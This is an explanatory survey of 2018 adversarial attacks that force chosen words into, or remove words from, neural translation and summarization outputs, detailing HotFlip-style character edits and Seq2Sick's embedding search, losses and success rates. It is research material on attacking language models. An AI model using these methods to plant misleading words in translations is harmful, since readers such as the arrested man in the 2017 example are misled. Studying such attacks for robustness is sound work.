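# Attacks that force chosen words or a different output from neural translation and summarization models

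## How translation and summarization models choose words, and what an attacker can aim for

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that takes one text as input and produces another. Its best-known use is machine translation, but it can also summarize, for example by turning the long opening sentence of a news story into a headline. Like other neural networks, these models have adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually only slightly, so that the model makes a mistake. Most early work on adversarial examples dealt with image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. In 2018, two groups attacked models that generate text, with full access to those models. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, altered characters in French, German and Czech sentences to remove or replace single words in the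 English translation. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, replaced whole words in English source texts so that words they had chosen appeared in the German translation or in the summary.

### How the model picks each word

The model splits text into tokens, which can be characters, pieces of words or whole words. It represents each token by an embedding, which is a list of numbers, usually several hundred long. An encoder processes the embeddings of the source text, and a decoder then writes the output one token at a time.

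In 2018 the encoder and decoder were usually recurrent networks, most often LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). The encoder reads the source from left to right. At each position $t$ it computes a new internal state from the current embedding and the previous state, $h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$. These states feed a context vector $c$, which in the simplest design is the last state. The decoder combines $c$ with the word it has just written to score every candidate for the next word, $z_t = g(y_{t-1}, c)$. According to Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the standard architecture for translation today is the transformer. It keeps a separate representation for every source token, and a cross-attention layer lets the decoder use all of them at each step.

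The scores in $z_t$ are logits, one for each token in the output vocabulary. Suppose the decoder is translating a sentence about a policeman and some protesters into German. It gives *hilft* (helps) a logit of 2, *unterstützt* (supports) a logit of 1 and *verhaftet* (arrests) a logit of 0, with all other tokens far below. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which here yields probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. An attacker who wants *verhaftet* in the output only has to raise its logit above the highest of the others, even if the model remains far from certain of it. Because each word the decoder writes becomes part of the input for the next, one changed word can change everything after it.

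Greedy decoding takes the top-scoring token at every step, which can miss the most probable sentence. In a toy example from Jurafsky and Martin, the vocabulary is *yes*, *ok* and an end marker. *Yes* has probability 0.5 as the first word and *ok* has 0.4, so greedy decoding starts with *yes*. But the best continuation after *yes* has a probability of only 0.4, for a total of 0.20, while *ok* is followed by a second *ok* with probability 0.7, for a total of 0.28. Beam search avoids this mistake by keeping several partial outputs at each step. With a beam width of 2, it keeps both *yes* and *ok*, compares their continuations and finds *ok ok*. Translation systems generally use widths between 5 and 10.

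Beam search complicates an attack because a word that ranks first at some position in one partial output is still lost if the search selects a different partial output. When Ebrahimi and colleagues compared their attacks, they used greedy decoding for both the attacker and the model under attack, because the gradients an attacker relies on do not pass correctly through an ordinary beam search.

### Measuring how much a text has changed

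Most of these studies compare texts with BLEU, a score from *Bleu* (2002), by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues. It counts how many of the one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in a text also occur in a reference text, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. (There is also a penalty for texts shorter than the reference.)

Take as the reference an English sentence that Cheng and colleagues use, "policeman helps protesters to keep the assembly in order", and put "arrests" in place of "helps". Eight of the nine words still match. So do six of the eight two-word sequences, five of the seven three-word sequences and four of the six four-word sequences:

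$$\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot\tfrac{6}{8}\cdot\tfrac{5}{7}\cdot\tfrac{4}{6}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.75$$

That is a high score for a sentence with a very different meaning. The sentence "the officer is helping demonstrators keep the gathering orderly" means nearly the same as the reference but scores 0 in the plain version of BLEU, because the two share no three-word sequence. BLEU measures overlap in wording, which reflects overlap in meaning only to the extent that the two are correlated.

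Attack studies use BLEU to compare different pairs of texts, which makes their scores easy to misread. A BLEU score between the attacked translation and a human translation measures damage, so the attacker wants it low. Ebrahimi and colleagues also compare the attacked translation with the model's original one, to check that the attack changed the intended word and left the rest alone. In that comparison, the attacker wants a high score. Cheng and colleagues compare the altered source text with the original, where a high score means the attacker changed little.

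### What the attacker knows, and why text resists

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the model's full architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker knows neither and can only send inputs and see the outputs. Some black-box attackers also see the model's scores, but a translation website normally returns only the translation. Some cruder black-box attacks on text add random typing errors without querying the model. An attacker can also use transfer, which means building the attack on their own model and then trying it on the one they cannot inspect.

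White-box access lets the attacker compute the gradient of a loss, a single number defined so that it falls as the output gets closer to the goal. In the policeman example, the loss could be the highest rival logit minus the logit of *verhaftet*, which starts at 2 and drops below zero once *verhaftet* has the highest logit. The gradient lists how steeply the loss rises or falls as each number in the input changes. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the network's weights, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input.

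An attacker can follow the gradient almost directly with an image, because thousands of pixel values can change by tiny amounts at once without anyone noticing. With text, a small step away from the embedding of "helps" lands on a point that belongs to no word, so the attacker has to replace it with a different word. The gradient only describes the slope at the starting point, so it gives an estimate of the replacement's effect, sometimes a poor one. The replacement is also visible to any reader and may change what the source text means. NIST names these two difficulties, discreteness and the need to preserve meaning, as the main ones for attacks on language models and related models.

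A translation model also has far more possible outputs than an image classifier, which might have 1,000 labels. The German-to-English model that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked had an output vocabulary of about 66,000 words, which allows roughly $10^{48}$ different ten-word sequences. Nearly all of them are gibberish that the model would never write, but an enormous number remain.

The discrete input looks like the more serious of the two obstacles. The evidence comes from image captioning, where the input is continuous but the output is still a sentence. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack on a captioning model with an image encoder and a recurrent decoder for words. The attack tried to make the model give each of 1,000 photographs the exact caption of a different photograph. It succeeded for 95.8% of them,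 using changes too faint to see. When the target was only three chosen keywords, the success rate was 96.0%. Audio is also continuous, and NIST cites an attack by Carlini and Wagner that alters a recording very slightly to make a speech-recognition model transcribe it as any text the attacker chooses.

The captioning attack was tested only on target captions that the model had already written for other images, though, so the attackers knew it could produce them. Chen and colleagues chose such targets on purpose, because a captioning model cannot write kinds of sentences that were not in its training data. They also found that an attack had to work through the decoder, as well as the image network, to control the words. Two standard attacks on the image network alone changed its label to the chosen one every time, but the caption mentioned the chosen object, or a broader category for it, in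 only 22.4% and 34.5% of cases.

### An arrest in 2017

On October 15, 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a picture on Facebook of himself with a cup of coffee and a cigarette, standing next to a bulldozer in the West Bank settlement of Beitar Illit. He added a good-morning greeting in Arabic, which Facebook's automatic translation turned into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*. Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement. Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*, writes that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post, and that the bulldozer added to the suspicion because attackers had used such vehicles before. The police discovered the mistake while questioning him and let him go. Much of this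 account comes from the newspaper *Haaretz*. The police confirmed the mistaken arrest but would neither confirm nor deny the paper's other details, according to The Express Tribune's *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017).

Nobody had tampered with the post. Facebook told Gizmodo that its translation system had made an error, but the cause of that error is less clear. Ebrahimi and colleagues, like Magid, report that the two Arabic expressions differ by a single character. Readers who discussed the case on the linguistics blog Language Log, under *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), were less sure. Some proposed a word that differs by one letter, but it means "slaughter", which is much stronger than "hurt". Others suggested a different lookalike or a rare dictionary sense of the original word.

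Ebrahimi and colleagues use the episode to argue that "attack them" is a much worse translation of "good morning" than "fish bicycle" would be. Readers can tell that "fish bicycle" is an error, but "attack them" is fluent, and beside a photograph of a bulldozer it was believable enough to lead to an arrest. BLEU gives both translations a score of 0 because neither shares a word with "good morning". An attack that only lowers the score might therefore produce nothing but obvious nonsense.

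### What an attacker can ask for

So it makes sense to sort attacks by what they demand of the output. In roughly rising order of difficulty, the attacker can ask for:

1. Any change at all. Cheng and colleagues leave this goal out as trivial, since swapping one "the" for an "a" would meet it. For models that read characters, even random typos do serious damage, as Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, found.
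2. The removal of one word. Losing "not" or "joked" can reverse what a sentence means. Ebrahimi and colleagues, who call this a "controlled" attack, also mention a benign use: a writer could make private details harder to translate.
3. The appearance of one chosen word, such as *verhaftet* in the sentence about the policeman. A great deal depends on the choice. Ebrahimi and colleagues use nth-most-likely targets, words that the model already ranks second, say, or hundredth at that point in the output, and they want the new word to replace a particular old one. Cheng and colleagues pick keywords at random from the vocabulary, leaving out very common words, and accept them anywhere in the output.
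4. The appearance of several chosen words together. All of them have to turn up, and two of them may compete for the same position.
5. One exact sentence, with every word in its place. Neither of the 2018 studies attempted this on text, and Cheng and colleagues remark that some sentences are impossible for such a model to generate.

Part of this order follows from logic. An attack that produces an exact sentence also produces every word in it, and one that produces three keywords produces each of them. Removal and insertion are not related in this way, because a model can write *verhaftet* in one place and keep *hilft* in another. Insertion includes removal only when the attacker requires the new word to replace the old one, as Ebrahimi and colleagues do. The differences in difficulty can also be small. In the captioning experiments, attacks aiming for one keyword succeeded 97.1% of the time,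 barely more often than those aiming for a complete sentence.

The non-overlapping attack that Cheng and colleagues introduced does not fit into this ordering. It requires the new output to differ from the original at every word position, but the attacker does not choose the replacement words. The attack can succeed without producing any word the attacker wanted, and a keyword attack can succeed even if every other word stays the same. The success rate for one goal is therefore a poor guide to the success rate for the other.

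The published success rates are consistent with three views of how much control an attacker has. The first is that the output is easy to steer, because changing a few words of the source is enough to put chosen words into it. The second is that the models are hard to control, because the changes are easy to notice and attackers cannot force whole sentences. Cheng and colleagues favour this view when they compare these models with image classifiers. The third is that the rates overstate the attacker's power, because in some of the counted successes the attack had written the target's meaning into the source text and the model translated it faithfully.

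## Removing or replacing one translated word by changing characters

Typing errors easily break neural translation models, which is one reason to expect that an attacker can steer them. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk added errors to French, German and Czech transcripts of TED talks and had neural systems translate them into English. One of their German systems had a BLEU score of about 35 on clean text. The score fell to 9 when they swapped two neighbouring letters in every word of four letters or more, and to 6 when they replaced one letter in each word with its neighbour on the keyboard. It fell to 14 with real misspellings from Wikipedia revisions and language learners' writing, even though these covered only about 40% of the words in the German test set.

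Google Translate was no more robust. Genuine misspellings lowered its German score from 38.7 to 18.6, and Google's own spell-checker raised it only to 25.0. In Czech, the spell-checker lowered the score slightly. A native German speaker, however, had no trouble with a passage full of scrambled words. Training on damaged text helped, as Ebrahimi and colleagues also found with gradient-guided edits, but Belinkov and Bisk found that it protected mainly against the kind of damage in the training text. For example, a German model trained on keyboard errors scored 33 on keyboard errors and about 1 on fully scrambled words.

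Random errors reduce translation quality much less in newer models. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) estimated how much scores on COMET, a measure of translation quality, would fall if letters were swapped in every German word. Good systems score almost 90. The estimated drop was about 66 points for a small model that translates only from German to English, and about 4 points for GPT-3.5.

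Random character errors ruin a translation but don't let an attacker control what the model produces instead. To target a particular word, the attacker has to find the few edits, among thousands of possible ones, that change the output as intended.

### Estimating the effect of an edit

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou found those edits with a method they had already used against text classifiers. In *HotFlip* (2017), Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues attacked a network that sorts news items into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one item switched its label from World, at 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, at 95%.

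The model looks up each character's embedding in a table, which is equivalent to multiplying the table by a one-hot vector that has a 1 for that character and a 0 for every other character in the alphabet. Ebrahimi (2018) explains in a doctoral dissertation that the attacker can therefore extend the gradient calculation past the embedding to the one-hot vector. This gives a slope for every character at every position, including characters that the text doesn't have there.

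Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ (a "flip") turns one entry of the vector from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The estimated change in the loss $J$ is then the difference between two slopes:

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

Suppose the source contains the German word *gut* (good), and the model leaves room for a fourth letter, which is blank. Here are some invented slopes for the last three positions:

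| Character | Position 2 (now *u*) | Position 3 (now *t*) | Position 4 (now blank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| *t* | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| *x* | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| blank | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

Flipping *u* to *x* should raise the loss by 0.9 − (−0.2) = 1.1. The other edits move letters to new positions, so the attacker can treat each of them as several flips at once:

- Swapping *u* and *t* gives *gtu*. The estimate is (0.6 + 0.2) + (0.5 − 0.1) = 1.2.
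- Deleting *u* gives *gt*, because *t* moves forward and leaves a blank behind. The estimate is (0.6 + 0.2) + (−0.3 − 0.1) = 0.4.
- Inserting *x* before *u* gives *gxut* and pushes two letters back. The estimate is (0.9 + 0.2) + (0.5 − 0.1) + (0.3 − 0.2) = 1.6.

The insertion has the highest total, but it also changes the most positions, three. HotFlip corrects for this by dividing each total by $\sqrt{2N}$, where $N$ is the number of flips. The corrected scores are 0.78 for the flip, 0.65 for the insertion, 0.60 for the swap and 0.20 for the deletion, so the attacker would choose the flip. This kind of correction made little difference in the translation experiments.

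One forward pass and one backward pass give all the slopes. Without the slopes, the attacker would have to run the model once for every candidate edit. Ebrahimi timed both approaches against a classifier, on texts that averaged 44 characters in an alphabet of 80, which allows roughly 3,500 flips. When one change was enough to fool the classifier, exhaustive search took 10.3 seconds to find it and gradient search took 0.11 seconds. But gradient search fooled the classifier with a single change in 34% of the texts, compared with 59% for exhaustive search.

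For translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues made the most promising flip in every word of the German test set and compared the estimated rise in loss with the true rise. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean the estimates ranked every case correctly. They concluded that the estimate is good enough for ranking edits. The test may slightly overstate the estimate's accuracy, because both quantities are summed over a sentence's words, so long sentences tend to have high values of both.

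### Aiming at one word

An attacker who only wants a bad translation uses the log-loss of the whole output, which is the sum of the negative log probabilities that the model gives to each word of the correct translation. To target one word, the attacker uses only that word's term in the sum.

In the earlier example about the policeman, the model gave *hilft* (helps) a probability of 67%, a log-loss of about 0.41, and *verhaftet* (arrests) a probability of 9%, a log-loss of about 2.41. To remove a word $t$ from the translation, the attacker maximizes its log-loss $J(x, y_t)$. Here, that raises the loss of *hilft* until another word is more probable. To replace $t$ with a new word $t'$, the attacker maximizes $-J(x, y_{t'})$, which lowers the loss of *verhaftet* until it is the most probable word.

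Neither formula has a term that preserves the rest of the translation. Ebrahimi suggests that the rest often stays the same because of attention, the mechanism by which the decoder weighs the source words again for each word it produces. A model with attention learns to match source words to output words, so damaging one source word often changes only one word of the translation.

One edit is often not enough. For removal, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a greedy search, which makes the edit with the best estimated effect, recomputes the gradient and repeats. For replacement, which is harder, they used a beam search over edits to the source text, separate from the decoder's own beam search. The search over edits ranks each series by the true loss so far plus the estimated effect of the next edit, and keeps the best five at each step. In both cases the attacker could change at most 20% of the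 characters. That allows 16 edits in an 80-character sentence, and a beam search that used them all would need about 80 forward and 80 backward passes.

They added the restriction that an edited word must not be another word in the model's vocabulary. Changing *nacht* (night) to *nackt* (naked), for example, would put "nude" into the translation, but that would be a correct translation of the edited word.

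### The models under attack

The models took the source as characters and produced the translation in whole words. Convolutional filters detected short letter patterns in each source word and combined them into one representation, which went into an LSTM. The training data were again TED talks, with 235,000 sentence pairs for French, 210,000 for German and 122,000 for Czech. Each test set had about 1,100 sentences. On clean text the models had BLEU scores of 37.5, 31.8 and 26.4 respectively, competitive with the entries in a 2016 translation contest that used the same talks.

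The models were still weak translators by later standards. The German model translated the unaltered German for "violin maker" as "wizard maker". It also moved a medical institution from Frankfurt to France and changed 1901 to 1931. Some of the words that the attacks removed or replaced may therefore have been easy to change.

Reading characters also made the models sensitive to small edits. A word-level model treats every unfamiliar string as the same unknown word, but a character-level model computes a representation for any string, which can be close to those of unrelated words. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' work on classifiers, changing "Alps" to "llps" made "lips", "laps" and "legs" the nearest words, and changing "local" to "loral" made "moral" the nearest word.

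### When random edits work almost as well

Before trying to control single words, Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how much character edits damaged translations overall. They made one edit in every word, chosen either by gradient or at random, and scored the resulting translations against human ones.

| Source language | Choice of edit | Flip | Insertion | Deletion | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
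| French | gradient | 4.27 | 4.74 | 4.99 | 4.87 |
| French | random | 6.98 | 4.85 | 5.86 | 5.20 |
| German | gradient | 4.50 | 3.91 | 5.63 | 4.94 |
| German | random | 6.87 | 4.31 | 5.73 | 4.74 |
| Czech | gradient | 4.31 | 4.66 | 6.30 | 6.05 |
| Czech | random | 6.09 | 5.86 | 6.62 | 5.82 |

Character changes chosen with full knowledge of the model were surprisingly little better than random ones. The gap was widest for flips, where the attacker can choose any letter and the gradient helps pick the right one. Swaps offer no choice of letter, and in German and Czech, random swaps did slightly more damage than chosen ones.

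Random edits are less effective against some other models. When Ebrahimi attacked the news classifier, gradient-guided beam search fooled it more than 90% of the time, while the same number of random changes succeeded only 2.7% of the time. A translation model must get a whole sentence right, so almost any disturbance lowers its score. Every attack left a BLEU score between about 4 and 7, a range too narrow to show much difference between a capable attacker and a random one.

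This is one reason Ebrahimi and colleagues argue for judging attacks on translation by whether they achieve a specific goal. The other, drawn from the 2017 arrest, is that some errors do far more harm than others. Undirected attacks can still do harm, however. In one example from Ebrahimi's dissertation, where the attack was only meant to lower the score, a stray letter in *RusslaFnd* turned "Local media blamed Russia for the incident" into "Local media were responsible for the incident". The error is fluent and damaging, but the attacker did not choose it and could not have counted on it.

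### Removing a word

A goal needs its own definition of success. For removal, Ebrahimi and colleagues took as the ideal result $T_p$ the original translation $T$ with a marker for an unknown word in place of the removed one. An actual result $T_{adv}$ counts as a success if it stays close enough to the original by comparison with that ideal:

$$\frac{\text{BLEU}(T, T_{adv})}{\text{BLEU}(T, T_p)} \ge \alpha$$

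The division accounts for the BLEU lost even in a perfect removal. In the earlier example, "policeman helps protesters to keep the assembly in order", replacing only "helps" gave a score of 0.75. If the attack also changes "order" to "peace", the score falls to 0.61, and the ratio is 0.61/0.75, or about 0.81. The attack succeeds if the threshold $\alpha$ is 0.8 and fails if it is 0.9. By the formula alone, an attack that changed nothing would also succeed, with a ratio of 1.33, so the formula needs a separate check that the word has gone.

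The success rates appear only as curves plotted against $\alpha$. They show the gradient-guided attacker removing words clearly more often than the random one in all three languages. The effort involved is easier to state exactly:

| Source language | Edits, gradient | Edits, random | Queries, gradient | Queries, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2,300 | 8,900 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 7,800 |
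| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1,200 | 6,100 |

The edit counts are averages over the attempts in which the word disappeared, regardless of how the rest of the sentence changed. The query counts also include failed attempts. The two attackers took about the same time, because the white-box attacker spent the time it saved on queries computing and sorting the gradients.

An average of fewer than two edits is the study's best evidence that outputs are easy to steer, though the comparison with a random attacker makes the gradient-based attack look somewhat better than it should. The random attacker picked one of the four kinds of edit and applied it without using the model's outputs to decide what to try next. A black-box attacker who kept only the edits that helped would presumably have needed fewer edits than the random one.

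The surviving sentences also vary in quality. In one example, the attacker changed *verdammt* (damned) to *öberdammt* in a sentence about what people expect of feminists. The original translation ended "so damn, so damn, so damn". The new one lost the swear word but also much of the other wording, and the BLEU ratio was 0.52. In another example, inserting two letters turned the name *Auguste* into *Afuiguste*, which changed the woman's name in the translation from "Augustine" to "Rutgers". Removing a word therefore does not necessarily leave a gap that a reader might notice.

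### Replacing a word with a chosen one

An ideal replacement puts the new word $t'$ exactly where the old one stood, and the rest of the definition stays the same. With a vocabulary of 49,000 to 69,000 words, Ebrahimi and colleagues expected the attack to fail for most target words, so they used the model's nth-most-likely word as the target. Targets lower in the model's ranking need a larger shift in the logits.

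Even the second-most-likely word was hard to force. The success rates are again only in graphs, but the vertical axes of the versions in Ebrahimi's dissertation end at 35% for French, 40% for German and 50% for Czech. The attack therefore failed at least half the time in every language, and more often than that in French and German. With the 100th-most-likely word, the success rate was over ten times lower, which puts it at a few percent at most. The gradient-guided attacker still did much better than the random one. (The decline with $n$ is not a general law: Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, found the opposite trend with a different attack.)

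In the best-known success, the German source describes a man as a violin maker and *Psychotherapeut*. The attacker replaced *c* with *6*, swapped *r* and *a*, and inserted an *i*, turning *Psychotherapeut* into *Psy6hothearpeiut*. This changed the word's translation from "a therapist's therapist" to "a psychopath". It also changed the translation of the German word for violin maker from "wizard maker" to "brick maker", although the attacker had not edited that word.

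Other replacements changed less of the translation. Changing *Feministin* to *FbeminisMin* turned "a safe feminist" into "a safe ruin" and left every other word alone, for a BLEU ratio of 1.00. Ebrahimi adds several more examples in which the attacker had little choice of target, since it was whatever word the model ranked second. In one, edits to two words changed the translation's description of autism from "very rare" to very common. In another, a single swap in *System* changed "there's no place in this system" to "there's no place in this scheme", which means nearly the same. Both count as replacing a word, because success does not depend on how much the meaning changes.

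Some of these results may be partly due to the edited string's resemblance to other words. *Psy6hothearpeiut* still begins like *Psychopath*. In another example from the dissertation, the attacker changed *Lücke* (gap) to *Zrcke*, and the translation changed from "gap" to "bridge" (*Brücke* in German). The vocabulary rule excludes real words but allows strings close to them. In such cases a person might arrive at the same word as the model, which makes it harder to say that the model was wrong.

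The example with the 100th-most-likely target needed far more drastic edits. In the source sentence, war is no longer a *Wettbewerb* (competition) between states. The attacker changed this ten-letter word to *erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt*, and the model output "a throwaway planet between states". The attack replaced "competition" with "throwaway" and left most of the sentence intact, with a BLEU ratio of 0.70, so it counts as a success at a threshold of 0.7 or below.

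Any reader of the German would notice the change, though, and Sadrizadeh and colleagues object to character edits in general because they are easy to detect. According to the 2019 paper *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi and colleagues did not explicitly evaluate whether the altered source kept its meaning. In their earlier HotFlip study, they did test readers, and crowd workers' median accuracy at sorting news items fell only from 87.5% to 85.7% after the attack. But those workers had a whole news item to read and only four topics to choose from, so the result is weak evidence of whether anyone could recover *Wettbewerb* from the 16 characters that replaced it. Without that word, the source has no single correct translation, so "throwaway" can't be judged an error.

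## How a search over word embeddings forces chosen keywords into the output

Seq2Sick, the attack by Cheng and colleagues, replaces whole words instead of characters. They posted it in March 2018 and published it at the AI conference AAAI in 2020. Some of its rules are looser than those of Ebrahimi and colleagues, since any word in the model's input vocabulary can replace a source word and the keyword can appear anywhere in the output. But the keywords are random, so the model may rank them very low before the attack.

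Cheng and colleagues also searched differently from Ebrahimi and colleagues, who estimated the effect of each possible edit and made the most promising one. Cheng and colleagues shifted the embeddings of all the source words at once, in whatever direction brought the keyword closer to appearing, and looked for real words near the shifted embeddings.

### Trading success against change

Suppose the source has $N$ words with embeddings $\mathbf{X} = (\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_N)$. The attacker adds a change $\delta_i$ to each embedding and looks for the set of changes $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ that solves

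$$\min_{\boldsymbol{\delta}} \; L(\mathbf{X} + \boldsymbol{\delta}) + \lambda R(\boldsymbol{\delta})$$

The attack loss $L$ is low when the output contains the keywords. $R$ measures how much the source has changed, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much success the attacker will give up for a smaller change.

Suppose one candidate text has an attack loss of 0.5 and a change of size 4, while another has a loss of 2 and a change of size 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the totals are 4.5 and 3, so the attacker prefers the second text. With $\lambda = 0.1$, they are 0.9 and 2.1, so the attacker prefers the first. A small $\lambda$ therefore makes the attack more likely to succeed, but the source text ends up looking less like the original.

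Seq2Sick applies each change to one source word, so it can replace words but not insert or delete them. The altered text always has as many words as the original.

### The loss for one keyword

In the example about the policeman, *hilft* (helps) had a logit of 2 and *verhaftet* (arrests) a logit of 0. The gap of 2 is what the attacker has to close. For a keyword $k$ at output position $t$, where $z_t^{(y)}$ is the logit of word $y$, the gap is

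$$\max_{y \neq k} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(k)}$$

The keyword may appear at any position, so the loss uses only the smallest gap. If *verhaftet* is 2 logits behind at the second position and 7 or more behind everywhere else, the loss is 2, and its gradient shows how to change the source to narrow that gap. If a later change to the source makes the gap smallest at another position, the search switches to that position.

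Cheng and colleagues also put a floor under the loss:

$$L = \min_{t} \; \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\; \max_{y \neq k} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(k)}\Big\}$$

The margin $\epsilon$ sets how far the keyword's logit must exceed the highest logit of any other word before the loss stops falling. If $\epsilon$ is 0, the loss stops falling once the two logits are equal. If $\epsilon$ is 1, it keeps falling until the keyword's logit is higher by 1, which makes the keyword about 2.7 times as probable as the next most likely word. A larger margin gives a more confident output and a higher success rate, but the search takes longer.

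The floor distinguishes this loss from the log-loss that Ebrahimi and colleagues used. Log-loss keeps falling as a word's probability climbs from 90% to 99% and beyond, so an attacker who minimizes it keeps optimizing for a word that is already in the output. With the floor, the gradient of a keyword's term drops to zero once the keyword has its margin, so the search can work on another keyword or undo changes it no longer needs.

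Cheng and colleagues used beam search with a width of 5 for summarization, so a keyword can have the top logit and still not appear in the output. This means the loss doesn't perfectly predict what the model will write. It doesn't inflate their success rates, because they counted a success only if the keywords were in the finished text.

(For the non-overlapping attack, they keep the same framework and swap in a loss that compares each original word with its strongest rival.)

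### When two keywords compete for one position

With several keywords, the natural step is to add up their losses. For a set of keywords $K$ this gives

$$L = \sum_{k \in K} \; \min_{t} \; \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\; \max_{y \neq k} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(k)}\Big\}$$

This sum has a flaw that a small example brings out. Suppose a summarization model is about to write the headline "troops leave", and the attacker wants both "police" and "arrest" in it. Here are some invented logits:

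| Word | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| troops | 5 | 1 |
| leave | 1 | 6 |
| police | 4 | 2 |
| arrest | 3 | 3 |

"Police" is 1 behind at position 1 and 4 behind at position 2. "Arrest" is 2 behind at position 1 and 3 behind at position 2. Both words have their smallest gap at position 1, so the loss is 1 + 2 = 3, and the search pushes both toward that position.

Suppose the attacker changes a source word, and the logits at position 1 become 4 for "troops", 6 for "police" and 5 for "arrest". For simplicity, the logits at position 2 stay the same. The headline is now "police leave". With a margin of 1, "police" contributes −1 to the loss. "Arrest" is 1 behind "police" at position 1, which is closer than it gets at position 2, so it contributes 1. The total loss is 0.

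If the attacker then raises "arrest" to 7 at position 1, it takes the lead and contributes −1, but "police" is now 1 behind and contributes 1. The total is still 0, and the headline is "arrest leave", without "police". When two keywords rank first and second at the same position, each one's gap is the negative of the other's. As long as neither leads by more than the margin, the gaps cancel, the gradient vanishes and the search stalls.

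Cheng and colleagues call this keyword collision, and they prevent it with a mask. The mask sets the gap at a position to infinity if a keyword already has the top logit there:

$$m_t(x) = \begin{cases} +\infty & \text{if the top word at position } t \text{ is in } K \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the headline is "police leave", the mask stops "arrest" from using position 1, so it has to use position 2, where it is 3 behind. The total loss rises to −1 + 3 = 2, but the gradient is now useful because raising "arrest" at position 2 no longer reduces the lead of "police" at position 1. Once "arrest" reaches 7 at position 2, against 6 for "leave", both keywords have their margin. The loss is then −2 and the headline is "police arrest".

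As printed, the formula applies the mask to every keyword, including the one that already occupies the position. "Police" would then lose credit for position 1 and start competing for position 2. Once both words were in place, both positions would be masked and the loss would be infinite, even though the attack had succeeded. But Cheng and colleagues' text describes the mask as a rule for placing the "remaining keywords", so a keyword that is already in place should keep its position, and the mask should apply only to the others.

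The keywords can have other words between them. In one translation example, the attacker wanted *Hund* (dog) and *sitzt* (sits) in the German version of a sentence about two men on a beach. The translation contained both, with the words for "who in the air" between them.

### Getting back to real words

So far the method treats embeddings as numbers that can take any value, but the attacker must eventually turn them back into words.

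The obvious method is to optimize the embeddings without restricting them to those of real words, then replace each altered embedding with that of the nearest word. Gong and colleagues had tried this against text classifiers. Cheng and colleagues tried it with the keyword attack on 100 texts from Gigaword, a collection of news sentences paired with headlines, and it failed on all of them.

They attribute this mainly to the number of dimensions. One of their summarization models used embeddings of 300 numbers each. Dividing each dimension into a low half and a high half gives $2^{300}$ compartments, or about $10^{90}$. A vocabulary of, say, 50,000 words leaves practically all of them empty. An optimizer that can move to any point will therefore usually end up far from every word, and the nearest word can have a completely different effect on the model.

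The solution is to round at every iteration. The attacker moves the embeddings a step, replaces each one with the nearest embedding in the model's input vocabulary $\mathbb{W}$, and computes the next gradient from there. This is projected gradient descent, a standard method for minimizing a function when only some points are allowed. Because each new gradient comes from a real sequence of words, the search can correct for errors from the previous rounding, which it couldn't do if it rounded only at the end.

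Projection makes every replacement in Seq2Sick a vocabulary word, and nothing in the attack's objective rules out a source word that simply means the keyword. Ebrahimi and colleagues forbade any edit that turned one word into another vocabulary word, because the model might then be translating the new word correctly. The vocabulary also includes the marker for unknown words, and in one summarization example the attack replaced the name of a Congolese town with that marker. An outsider couldn't type the marker itself but could get the same effect with any string outside the vocabulary.

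### Keeping most of the words unchanged

Attacks on images often measure the change by its squared length, $\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2^2$. This works badly for text because it penalizes a few large changes more than many small ones. Moving ten words by 0.1 each gives a penalty of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, while moving a single word by 1 gives a penalty of 1. Nearly every word therefore moves a little, and Cheng and colleagues found that most of them end up as different words.

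They used the group lasso instead, which adds up the lengths without squaring them:

$$R(\boldsymbol{\delta}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \|\delta_i\|_2$$

Now the ten small moves and the single large one both have a penalty of 1. More importantly, squared lengths add almost no penalty for a tiny first movement, so any word with the slightest influence on the keyword starts to move. The group lasso penalty grows in proportion to distance from the start, so a word whose embedding hasn't moved yet will move only if doing so lowers the attack loss by more than $\lambda$ per unit of distance. Most words don't meet this condition, so their embeddings stay exactly where they are.

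Each group in the group lasso is the set of numbers that make up one word's embedding. The attacker wants to limit how many words change. An ordinary lasso would penalize each number separately and tend to leave most of them unchanged, but the few that did change might be spread over every word in the sentence.

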